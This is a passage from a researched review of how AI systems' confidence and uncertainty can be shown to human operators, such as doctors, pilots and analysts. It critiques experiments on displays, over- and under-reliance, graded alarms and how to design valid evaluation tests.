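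People working with the network therefore did better than people or the network alone, which is unusual in research on human–AI teams. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that the network was good at recognising roofs and car parks, while people knew that such restaurants tend to be on main roads. The evidence that highlighting helps is much stronger than the evidence that soft highlighting beats boxes, because the difference between those two formats narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers scored each person separately. The participants were novices, and trained analysts might need less help.

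Marks on an image tend to work better than information beside it, but they do more harm when they are wrong. Gastelum (2020) reported an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in which people searched for a perfect letter T. Boxes, heat maps and shaded areas on the image mostly helped more than a chart or text at the side. A correct mark raised accuracy from 74% to over 90%. When the software missed the target and marked something else, accuracy fell from 71% to about 68%. The experiment did not vary the confidence shown with each mark.

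### Uncertain outlines

Software can assign high confidence to the presence of a tumour on a scan but low confidence to the position of its edge. A confidence figure for the label "tumour" does not measure how reliable that edge is. This matters in radiotherapy, where doctors outline the tumour to decide which tissue to irradiate.

To make an uncertainty map, designers can have several neural networks outline the same tumour and count how many include each point. If four out of five networks include a point, it scores 80%. This score measures only how far the networks agree until someone has checked it against experts' outlines. Filling the area with colour would hide the tissue, so a better display might draw thin lines where the score crosses 10%, 50% and 90%. The lines would be close together where the tumour's edge is clear and further apart where it is doubtful. The doctor could press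 a key to hide the lines and see the bare scan.

Such a map doesn't show how much the tumour's volume could vary. Suppose the software outlines a round tumour with a radius of 10 mm, and the true edge could be 1 mm further in or out. If the whole outline is 1 mm too far in, the true volume is 33% larger than the outlined volume (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). If some parts are too far in and others too far out, the errors in volume may nearly cancel. Both cases can produce the same map, so a doctor who chooses a treatment by volume also needs a range for the volume. The map also can't show a tumour that all the networks missed, because that part of the scan would have no lines.

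In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 participants to correct boxes that a program had drawn around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in street photographs for training self-driving cars. Half of the participants saw box borders coloured from blue, where the program's confidence in the position was high, to red, where it was low. Only the border was coloured, so that the colour did not cover the object.

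The researchers measured accuracy as the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. The program's own boxes scored 86.9%. Participants raised this to 88.28% without colours and 88.98% with them. For a box 100 pixels wide that is too far to one side, the improvement from adding colours is equivalent to reducing the error from 6.2 pixels to 5.8. Participants also took slightly less time with the colours, 24.76 seconds per image compared with 26.69.

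These gains are small, and the evidence for the time saved is weak. The time saving was significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes that the colours can't slow people down. Without that assumption, the gain in accuracy was significant (p = 0.030) but the time saving was not (p = 0.086). Except on the harder images, the gain in accuracy also shrank and lost significance when the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the program's boxes.

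The colours had a clearer effect on which boxes people corrected. People who saw them concentrated on the doubtful boxes, whereas without them people mostly adjusted boxes the program had placed with high confidence and left many of the doubtful ones alone. A doctor checking dozens of outlines could benefit in the same way, though a tumour's edge is much harder to judge than a car's.

### Fading the prediction itself

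In *Shades of Uncertainty*, Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026) studied a program that predicts the course of Alzheimer's disease over two years and draws its prediction as a striped image. Each stripe represents a point in time, and its colour shows the patient's predicted state: green for normal, blue for mild impairment and red for Alzheimer's. One version marked high uncertainty with a black strip at the side. The other kept the strip and also made the colours darker and less vivid where the prediction was uncertain.

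In the first study, 37 people, mostly graduate students, judged when each of 12 patients would get worse. They were more confident in their decisions with the strip alone (8.70 out of 10, against 6.83 with the faded colours) and trusted the predictions more, but they rated the system as more reliable with the faded colours. The same two averages appear in the paper for a separate comparison of how much participants knew about the model, so one pair may be a mistake.

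Ten experts then judged six patients, seeing each patient in both versions. They also had more confidence in their decisions with the strip alone, but they trusted the system more with the faded colours. The trust ratings may reflect only which version the experts preferred, not how much they trusted either. On all four scales, the two versions' average ratings add up to exactly 10 and their standard deviations are identical, as they would be if each expert had divided ten points between the versions.

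The experts changed their judgement of the same patient between versions in 23 of 66 cases, according to the paper, although ten experts judging six patients would give only 60 cases. Some would probably have changed their minds even if they had seen the same version twice. Neither study measured whether people's judgements were correct, so the results can't show which version is better for patients.

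Some participants said the faded colours looked "blurred" or "noisy" and made it hard to see where one state ended and the next began. Fading weakened the colours that showed the diagnosis. It also made uncertain colours darker, whereas MacEachren and colleagues' participants expected uncertain symbols to be lighter. A simpler design would keep the diagnosis in full colour and use the strip at the side to show several levels of uncertainty instead of two.

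## What operators do with a confidence signal

A display that is easy to read doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Many of the experiments on format compared one way of showing confidence with another, which doesn't test whether operators need the signal at all. Testing that requires comparing people who see the system's confidence alongside its advice with people who get the same advice without it. Two experiments did this, one with pilots and one with students directing uncrewed vehicles, and reached opposite results.

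### Pilots and vehicle controllers

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

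Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no such benefit. In their study, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on its travel time, its fuel use and how easily others could detect it, with adjustments for conditions such as rain along the route. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and then learned which vehicle was correct.

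About half of the students (67) also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Label shown | Advice that was right | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections | All decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
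| "Highly confident" | 90% | 91% | 64% | 88% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 60% | 87% | 74% | 82% |
| Both labels together | 75% | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| No label | 75% | 88% | 73% | 84% |

The students used the labels. When the program was only somewhat confident, they took longer to reach correct decisions (12.0 seconds against 10.3) and rejected more of its recommendations, both wrong and right. Overall, though, the group with labels did no better than the group without.

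Showing the program's reasons did help. In half of the missions, bar graphs showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. With the graphs, correct acceptances rose from 85% to 91% among students without confidence labels and from 87% to 91% among those with them. Correct rejections hardly changed, even though the graphs made the program's errors visible. For example, the rain symbol was missing if the program had not accounted for rain on the route. Students with both labels and graphs did no better than students with graphs alone, although Tatasciore and colleagues had thought a low-confidence label might prompt students to examine the graphs more closely.

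### Why the results differ

The two systems differed greatly in how often their low-confidence advice was right. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. If each level appeared equally often and there were only two possible answers, a pilot who always followed the aid would be right 57% of the time. A pilot with no knowledge of icing who followed the aid at high confidence and did the opposite at low confidence would be right 82% of the time.

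Many pilots habitually rejected all low-confidence advice. This worked well on average, though it meant rejecting the quarter of that advice that was right. But if an aid choosing between two answers is right only 25% of the time at low confidence, its designers could make it recommend the other answer in those cases. Part of the display's benefit may therefore have come from correcting for a flaw that better software would not have.

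The vehicle program did not have this flaw. Even its low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so a student who rejected all of it would have been right in only 40% of those missions, compared with the 82% that students achieved. By a standard calculation, a perfectly rational person who could tell right advice from wrong as well as these students did would have gained only about 1.5 percentage points from the labels. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small gain.

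The pilots were also busier, because they had to fly the aircraft while diagnosing the ice. The students had one task and enough time to check the advice. In 20 practice missions without the program, the students had been right about 83% of the time, so they were better at the task than the program. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies which found benefits from graded alarms had given people a second task. A signal that shows which recommendations to check is more useful to someone who has no time to check them all.

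The pilots could also try another response when the first one failed, and falling confidence gave them a reason to do so, whereas a student's choice ended the mission. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so their separate effects are unknown. The results with pilots are encouraging for experts who must decide quickly and can revise their decisions, but the study had only 15 people in each group, and the aid's low-confidence advice was unusually poor.

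### High confidence in wrong advice

Using a confidence signal becomes a problem when the signal is misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a recommendation labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The recommendations, half of which were right, came from a script that participants believed was an AI system.

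In eight puzzles, the confidence matched the result (high when the advice was right, low when it was wrong), and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. In seven others, confidence was high when the advice was wrong or low when it was right, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The advice in the remaining five had medium confidence.

Participants who started with a wrong answer usually switched when correct advice came with high confidence, but usually kept their answer when it came with low confidence. Most participants who started with the right answer kept it whatever the advice, though switching was more common when wrong advice came with high confidence.

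Fregosi and colleagues call the matching cases "calibrated" and the others "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of many cases taken together. The vehicle program's labels were perfectly calibrated, yet in every 100 missions it gave 30 right recommendations with low confidence and 5 wrong ones with high confidence. Those 35 missions would count as miscalibrated by the puzzle study's definition.

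The puzzle study actually measured discrimination, which was perfect in the eight matching cases and perfectly reversed in the seven others. No real system discriminates perfectly, and few would be completely reversed. So the 18-point difference doesn't show how much a hospital would gain from recalibrating its software, because recalibration usually corrects the level of the confidence figures but not their order.

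The study also didn't test the advice without confidence labels, so it can't show whether the labels helped overall. Participants followed the labels even though they were nearly useless over the whole session, with high and low confidence matching the result in only 8 of 15 cases. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so some of the difference may be due to which puzzles were in each group of puzzles.

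### Whether people notice that the figures are wrong

An operator who realised that a system was overconfident could allow for it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice. They asked 126 people to identify the city in each of a series of photographs from three options. Participants first chose alone, then saw an AI system's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The system was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

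Only 29% of people shown confidence figures that were too low noticed the problem, and only 26% of those shown figures that were too high did. Most people in both groups thought the figures were about right.

The false figures still affected their decisions. Inflated confidence raised the researchers' measure of over-reliance from 28% to 41%, and understated confidence raised their measure of under-reliance from 73% to 83%. The system's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with accurate figures, but by only 7.2 points with inflated figures and 6.5 with understated ones. For example, someone who is 75% sure of their own answer should normally keep it when the system has a 70% chance of being right, but will be tempted to switch if the screen shows 80%.

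It isn't surprising that so few people noticed, since this group received no feedback on the system's accuracy and a 10-point gap is hard to detect even with feedback. An operator who kept a perfect tally would need about 80 cases with known outcomes before the difference between 70% and 80% clearly stood out from chance.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned the right answer after each practice photograph and saw a summary of the system's performance. About three-quarters of those with wrongly calibrated systems now recognised the problem.

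Knowing that the system was overconfident did not improve people's decisions. They accepted fewer of its errors but also rejected more of its correct suggestions. The sensible response would have been to subtract about 10 points from each confidence figure. Instead, people trusted the predictions themselves less, with the average rating falling from 5.2 to 4.4, although the system was as accurate as before.

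People's average trust in the underconfident system's predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4 when they learned that it was underconfident, even though this meant its advice was more reliable than its confidence figures suggested. They seem to have treated any fault in the figures as a sign that the whole system was poor. A warning such as "this tool tends to be overconfident" is therefore a bad substitute for correcting the figures, which designers can often do with a few hundred past cases.

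### Experts

There is little evidence that doctors and soldiers use a confidence signal better than students and online volunteers, even though they know more about the task. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gained nothing on average from the program's probabilities, and the soldiers tested in virtual reality may have become less cautious about shooting.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. The model misclassified six of the nine. The experts agreed with its wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude from this that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance.

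However, the researchers had chosen the images so that three of the six errors came with low uncertainty scores. In half of the 30 responses, the score was misleadingly low, and an expert who relied on it would have agreed with the error. The total of 12 doesn't separate these responses from the ones where the score was a fair warning. The study also had no group without scores, so the experts might have accepted even more errors without them.

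The experts then saw which parts of each image had made the model uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in its right answers and lower their confidence in wrong answers that had high uncertainty scores. The effect was mixed for wrong answers with low scores. In four responses, an expert became more confident in a wrong answer because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts about the image. That is a poor reason to be more confident, since a model can identify the ambiguous part of a cell and still misclassify it.

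In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) studied a less urgent hospital task. Their software forecasts how much care a ward will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. At one hospital, 12 ward managers and their assistants and 4 nurses used versions with and without shaded bands showing 95% prediction intervals around the forecasts. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 without the bands and 3.94 with them.

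Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad. A manager who realises that absences are hard to predict might arrange for an extra nurse to be on call. But the participants' confidence was not significantly linked to how well they answered questions about the schedule, and many misread the bands. They scored at least 0.94 out of 1 when asked which days needed action, on a measure that penalises both missed days and days chosen wrongly. Their score fell to 0.38 when they were asked on which days the forecast of care was least uncertain, even though they could open an on-screen explanation that a wider band means more uncertainty.

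The bands also had little chance to improve the managers' answers, because an overview on the same screen already marked the days that needed action. The bands made the managers less sure of themselves but did not change what they should do. A more useful version might show the chance that a shift will be short of staff, which a manager could compare with the cost of booking an extra nurse.

### Effects on trust

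*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared messages with and without uncertainty. On average, communicating uncertainty had no effect on trust in the source, and the result was the same for the seven studies without major methodological limitations. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies found no effect. This evidence supports neither the worry of some designers that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in a system nor the expectation of others that it will increase trust.

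These studies examined how audiences judge a communicator, not how operators work with a machine, and most of the communicators were fictitious. But the vehicle experiment had a similar result. The students' average trust in the program did not differ significantly between the versions with confidence labels (2.57 out of 5) and without them (2.44).

Average trust can stay the same even when people use the labels, because they may rely on the program more in some missions and less in others. A good confidence signal should produce this pattern. A hospital that measured only its doctors' average trust before and after adding a display would miss this effect.

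Ratings of usefulness can also mislead. In the puzzle study, participants rated the advice 2.48 out of 4 when it came with high confidence and 1.87 with low confidence. Whether the confidence matched the result made much less difference (2.21 when it did and 2.09 when it didn't). If hospitals chose software by such ratings, developers would have a reason to make it sound more certain.

### Graded alarms

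Many systems stay silent until they detect a possible danger, and their designers must decide what level of confidence should trigger an alarm. An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, has more than two stages, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high".

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports that three-stage alarms can lead to more accurate decisions than binary ones. This is probably because a binary alarm sensitive enough to catch most dangers also sounds for many harmless events, and people start to ignore it. With a graded alarm, they can respond to the strong warnings and deal with the weak ones when they have time.

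A stricter binary alarm may work as well as an alarm with more stages. *Do we really need more stages?* compared several alarms, which participants used while also working on a second task. Only a four-stage alarm and a stricter binary alarm helped people and machine together separate real dangers from false ones better than a sensitive binary alarm did. Participants also missed the fewest dangers with the stricter binary alarm, even though it fails to sound for more of them than the sensitive one does.

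For example, suppose a sensitive sonar alarm sounds for 100 objects, including all 20 mines in the area. If the crew has grown tired of false alarms and checks only a random half of the objects, it will miss about 10 mines. A stricter alarm sounds for 30 objects, 15 of which are mines. If the crew trusts this alarm and checks all 30, it will miss only the 5 mines that didn't set it off.

A graded alarm could mark those 30 objects as "mine" and the other 70 as "possible mine". A crew that checked only the objects marked "mine" would miss the same 5 mines as with the stricter alarm. The "possible mine" label is useful only if the crew has time to check some of those 70 objects. If it never has time, designers can raise the threshold of the binary alarm instead, provided they know how the crew will respond.

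### Cues that appear only when needed

Another approach is to show a cue only when the operator seems to be relying on the system too much or too little. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. The drone could inspect automatically, but its reliability could change with the weather. Software monitored how people relied on the automatic inspection, and when their reliance seemed wrong, it displayed one of four types of cue to make them reconsider.

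*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, a later paper on a related method, reports that cues of this sort improved trust and team performance. One reason it gives for preferring them to a permanent display is that constantly monitoring confidence can add to an operator's workload. It also describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a confidence cue, then compares the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue.

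To detect wrong reliance, the software has to estimate when its answers are likely to be worse than the operator's. If it can't detect that fog has made its camera unreliable, it will show no cue in fog. Estimating the operator's accuracy is difficult too. In the pothole task, the researchers controlled the drone's reliability, but a hospital would have to estimate how accurate each doctor is on each kind of scan. Occasional cues are therefore safest for causes of error the software can detect directly, such as a dirty lens or a missing blood test.

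### Deciding before seeing the advice

In both the puzzle study and the city study, people gave their own answer before they saw the system's. A radiologist who works in this order can't simply copy the program's answer, and the hospital gets a record of what the radiologist could see unaided.

Deciding first takes more time, however, and people may become attached to their first answer. In both studies, participants often kept a wrong answer when the system offered the right one, especially if the system's confidence was low. But everyone in these studies answered first, so the results don't show whether seeing the advice at the start would have helped or hurt. An air defence crew with a minute to decide may have no time to record an opinion first. Breast screening readers can do so more easily, because they work through a long list without an immediate emergency.

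### Practice

Operators need to learn how often the system is right at each level of confidence, and what to do at that level. The students in the vehicle study learned what the labels meant in training and received feedback after each of the 200 missions, yet the labels did not improve their performance overall. Practice can't make up for a signal that adds little to what operators already know, but it can prevent harmful habits.

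The pilots' habit of rejecting all low-confidence advice, for example, suited an aid whose low-confidence advice was usually wrong, but would have been disastrous with the vehicle program. The system's advice in training cases should therefore be as accurate at each confidence level as it will be in use. If trainers pick out the system's most dramatic failures to keep people alert, operators will learn to reject advice that is usually right. Training should also include some high-confidence errors, so that operators know these will occur even when the confidence figures are well calibrated.

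The instruction shown with a low confidence figure also matters. "Check this against the patient's history" is better than "be careful" because it gives the doctor something to do other than reject the advice.

### Letting the software combine the opinions

Even with practice, people may be bad at combining their own opinion with the system's. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the program's evidence far too little weight. The software could combine the two opinions for them, and the University of California, San Francisco has registered a trial of this idea, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The researchers plan to recruit 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each will review eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five diagnoses from the patient's history, before and after seeing an AI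 system's output.

The output will be either the system's own probability for each diagnosis or an updated version of the clinician's estimate. Tundra Space's *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, a copy of the registry entry, gives the example "Your assessment: 45% -> Updated assessment: 72%". The odds rise from 45:55 to about 72:28, so the AI evidence has multiplied them by about 3.1. The same evidence would raise another clinician's estimate from 10% to only 26%.

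This would correct the underweighting but not the radiologists' other mistake, counting the same evidence twice. In the registry's example, the system's reasons for suspecting a heart attack include pain spreading to the left arm, which a clinician would normally learn from the patient's history. If both the multiplier and the clinician's estimate take the arm pain into account, the updated figure will be too high.

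The trial will also test whether 95% intervals around the probabilities help. Each form of output will appear with and without intervals, and half of the cases will contain deliberately misleading advice. The intervals will extend about 12 to 15 percentage points either side of the figure when the advice is accurate, and will be 1.5 times as wide when it is misleading. Their width will therefore be unusually good at separating right advice from wrong, as in the matching cases in the puzzle study. If the intervals help, the trial will show that clinicians can use a reliable warning, but a real system may give narrow intervals when it is wrong.

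According to Tundra Space's copy, the trial was due to start in February 2026 and finish in December. In May, UCSF still listed it as not yet accepting participants. No results appear to be public.

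## Testing a display and checking it in service

A hospital or an army can use published experiments to decide which displays are worth trying, but not to predict how its own operators will respond to a particular one. The design team has to test the display with those operators and keep checking it once it is in use.

### Setting up the test

The test needs a version with no confidence figure, because otherwise it can show only that one display is better than another. Another version should give only the system's overall reliability, which is all the control group of pilots had in the icing experiment. If operators do as well with "right in 90% of cases" as with a figure for each case, they don't need the case-by-case figures. If the team is still choosing between two display formats, it can test both.

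Many experiments don't compare uncertainty displays with a version that leaves the uncertainty out. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 86 studies of uncertainty graphics published between 1987 and 2018, which contained 372 analyses. Only 26% of the analyses included a version without uncertainty, while 46% compared uncertainty displays solely with each other. The review also recommends testing a plain sentence, in case the graphic is unnecessary.

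The versions being compared should differ in only one respect. Mason, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation*, criticise the first experiment with job figures because it compared static error bars with animated draws. The benefit could have come from the movement, the shapes or showing individual outcomes.

The participants should be people who will use the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice, and 20 of them used novices. Novices can behave differently from professionals. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. For several versions of the AI's advice, the volunteers made more errors than the tutors when the AI was wrong. The two groups did not differ significantly without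 AI suggestions, which suggests that the gap came from how they treated the advice.

The test cases must include some that the system gets wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays once without AI results and then three times with them. The researchers supplied the AI results themselves and made 12 of them wrong (eight false alarms and four misses). The first reading shows which errors the radiologists would have made without AI, but because it always came before the others, practice could also have affected the later readings.

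Participants need to know what counts as a good decision. If a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the scoring should penalize it nine times as heavily. Researchers should use the same scoring to reward participants and to judge them, and should judge each decision by its average score over the possible outcomes. Under this scoring, treating every patient who has a 15% chance of a bleed is the best decision, even though 85% of them will be treated unnecessarily.

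Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Researchers concluded in 39 of them that people's decisions were flawed, but in only 10 of those 39 had they given participants enough information to work out the best decision. In the paper's hypothetical example, people decide whether to book flights after seeing "the model's confidence in its prediction", without being told how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence is a probability of. Participants who guessed differently would be solving different problems, and the researchers could mistake a reasonable guess for a bias.

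Finally, the team should choose its main outcome measure before collecting data, because different measures can give very different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong recommendations. In 40 cases, the operators had already made the same mistake. In the other 60, they started with a different answer and switched to the system's 15 times. They therefore accepted 55 of the 100 wrong recommendations, and counting all of these as over-reliance gives a rate of 55%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI, which would make the rate 15 out of 60, or 25%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a similar measure that counts correct first judgements overturned by wrong advice. This measure isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires operators to record an opinion first, which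 they may not do in normal work.

A team that looked at all these measures after the test could usually find one that favoured its display. The main outcome should therefore be the average loss from the decisions, with over-reliance and under-reliance reported alongside to help explain the result.

### Preferences, trust and probability reading

Asking operators whether they like a display is much easier than measuring their decisions. In the review by Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 43% of the analyses used self-reported measures, such as satisfaction or confidence, and only 3.8% compared decisions with a rational standard.

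People's confidence in their own answers is a particularly poor measure of whether a display works. A display that reveals real doubt should make people less sure of some answers, so a researcher who treats higher confidence as success will reject it. Mason, Cook and colleagues describe a study that advised against certain uncertainty displays for this reason. People also tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Confidence is informative only if researchers separate confidence in right answers from confidence in wrong ones, and just two of the 86 studies in the earlier review did so.

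Trust ratings have a similar problem. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system because it agrees with them, or distrust it but have to rely on it anyway. In either case, the rating doesn't show whether the person can tell the system's good advice from its bad advice.

Reading a probability correctly is closer to making a good decision, but people can still be better at one than the other, as they were in the experiment with imaginary sports teams. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) calculated that participants would have earned less by acting on the probabilities they had estimated than they did with their actual decisions. A test based on estimates alone would therefore have made the graphs look less useful than they were. However, the estimates did not affect participants' pay, and the estimation question was harder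 to answer from the graphs than a question about the chance of winning would have been.

### The best result a display allows

An operator who makes 90% of decisions correctly may be using a display very well or ignoring it, depending on how easy the task is. Wu and colleagues therefore compare people's results with those of an imaginary *rational agent*, who makes the best possible use of the information. They calculate two scores for this agent:

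- The *baseline* is the agent's average score without seeing the display, knowing only how often each outcome occurs.
- The *benchmark* is the agent's average score with the display.

The value of the information in the display is the difference between the benchmark and baseline scores. An operator relying on the display alone cannot be expected to score above the benchmark, and one who scores below the baseline would have done better by choosing the best fixed action every time.

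Their example is a decision about whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Failing to salt before a freeze costs 100 points, and salting unnecessarily costs 10. By the formula given earlier, salting is worthwhile when the chance of a freeze is above 10/110, or about 9%. The forecast always has an average temperature of 5°C, but its spread varies, giving four equally common kinds of night:

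| Chance of a freeze | Best action | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62% | Don't salt | −0.62 |
| 4.78% | Don't salt | −4.78 |
| 10.56% | Salt | −8.94 |
| 15.87% | Salt | −8.41 |

The average of these scores, −5.69, is the benchmark. Someone who never sees the spread knows only that the overall chance of a freeze is 7.96%. Since this is below 9%, their best choice is never to salt, which gives a baseline score of −7.96. The display is therefore worth the difference, 2.27 points a night. A display that showed only the average temperature would be worth nothing, because the average never changes.

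These calculations need no participants, so a team can do them before the test. If each point were worth one cent on top of a dollar per night, participants would earn 92.0 cents on average without looking at the display and 94.3 cents by using it perfectly. Few people would study a display carefully for an extra 2.3 cents, so a poor result might be due more to the pay than to the display.

After the test, the same method can help show what went wrong. Suppose participants estimate the chance of a freeze on the four kinds of night as 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They can tell the nights apart, but all their estimates are above 9%, so they salt every night and score −9.20, which is worse than never looking. Wu and colleagues call this *optimisation loss*, and training might correct it. If participants instead estimated 8% for every night, they would have failed to get the information from the graph.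 This is *belief loss*, and the remedy is a better graph.

The bus riders who used 50-dot plots earned 97% of the best possible payoff, but the baseline was also high. Wu and colleagues found that someone who left at the best fixed time every day, without looking at the display, would have earned between 90% and 96%, depending on the version of the task. In the version with television and brunch, using the display perfectly for all 40 decisions would have added only six cents to a payment of $1.98.

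Wu and colleagues' analysis also changed the ranking of the displays. Averaged over all 40 decisions, a sentence giving a 60% chance came first in two of the three versions, while the 50-dot plots came fourth, fourth and eighth. The researchers could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly, so the new ranking is uncertain too.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the idea to AI advice. They consider only cases in which the person and the system disagree, and separate how often the person follows the system from how well the person chooses when to follow it. Suppose there are 100 disagreements, each with two possible answers, so that one side is always right:

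| Cases | System right | Decisions right with perfect use of the display | Decisions right in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with high confidence | 40 | 40 (follows all 50) | 28 (follow 30) |
| 50 with low confidence | 20 | 30 (follows none) | 26 (follow 20) |
| All 100 | 60 | 70 | 54 |

The operators in the test followed the system 50 times, the same number as the perfect user, but they often chose the wrong cases. Until they learn to choose better, they would get more decisions right (60) by following the system every time.

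The target for over-reliance shouldn't be zero. In the example, even the perfect user accepts 10 of the system's 40 wrong answers, because the system gave them with high confidence. Rejecting those 10 would also mean rejecting many correct answers that looked the same.

### How many errors the test needs

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is to test how operators handle its errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and 30 readers each judge 40 cases with each display. Only 60 of the 1,200 readings per display would involve wrong advice.

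Suppose the new display reduces over-reliance from 30% to 20%, which would be a large improvement. If all the readings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 60 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 60) ≈ 0.079

The 10-point improvement is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. A conventional significance test would detect it about one time in four. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 290 errors per display, or 5,800 readings.

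The readings are not independent either. If all 30 readers see the same 40 cases, the 60 errors come from only two cases, and the result may depend on their peculiarities. Some readers also trust the system more than others do, so each reader's responses to its errors are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1 and each reader sees ten errors, the test needs about 550 errors instead of 290. Having every reader use both displays, in random order and with different cases for each, makes differences between readers affect the comparison much less.

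A test can reveal a very large effect even if the system makes fewer errors. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) tested headset cues meant to help people search for a target. It had only a sixth as many trials with wrong cues as with correct ones, so the results for wrong cues were less precise. The harm was still obvious, because people made errors in about 92% of trials when a cue marked the wrong location, compared with about 30% when they had no cue.

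The usual solution is to add more errors to the test, but this changes how people behave. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw an AI system make errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks. The more errors they saw, the less they would pay to use it. Research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people detect more of a machine's failures when it fails more often. The experiment in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* gives weaker support. People with detailed explanations rejected less of the wrong advice when the system was more reliable, but reliability had no significant effect overall.

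Radiologists show a similar effect with rare diseases. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment that added test mammograms to the normal work of a practice with 14 radiologists, where about 0.3% of patients had cancer. The radiologists missed more of the cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancer was common. A display tested on cases with many system errors may therefore look safer than it will be on a ward, where such errors are rarer.

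Adding errors can also spoil the calibration of the display. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, the system marks 900 at 98% confidence and 100 at 68%. The figures are accurate, so it makes 18 errors in the first group and 32 in the second, or 5% overall. A researcher builds a test of 40 cases by drawing 10 at random from the wrong answers and 30 from the right ones:

| Confidence shown | Right in normal use | Right in the test, on average |
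|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 89% |
| 68% | 68% | 25% |

In this test, operators should reject most advice marked 68%, even though the same advice is usually right in normal use. A safer method is to choose extra cases by their confidence level, without looking at whether the system was right. If half the test cases come from each level, both confidence figures stay accurate and 17% of the advice is wrong. Thirty readers judging 40 cases each would then see about 200 errors. Only about 12 of these would be marked with high confidence, so the team would still need a larger sample to study high-confidence errors, which are the most misleading.

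Evaluators also need to adjust the results to the proportion of advice that is wrong in normal use. Suppose that operators with the display accept 92% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, and operators without it accept 94% and 30%. If there are two possible answers and 25% of the advice is wrong, the display raises correct decisions from 88% to 89%. If only 5% is wrong, it lowers them from 92.8% to 91.4%, because the operators reject too much correct advice. The display could still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice.

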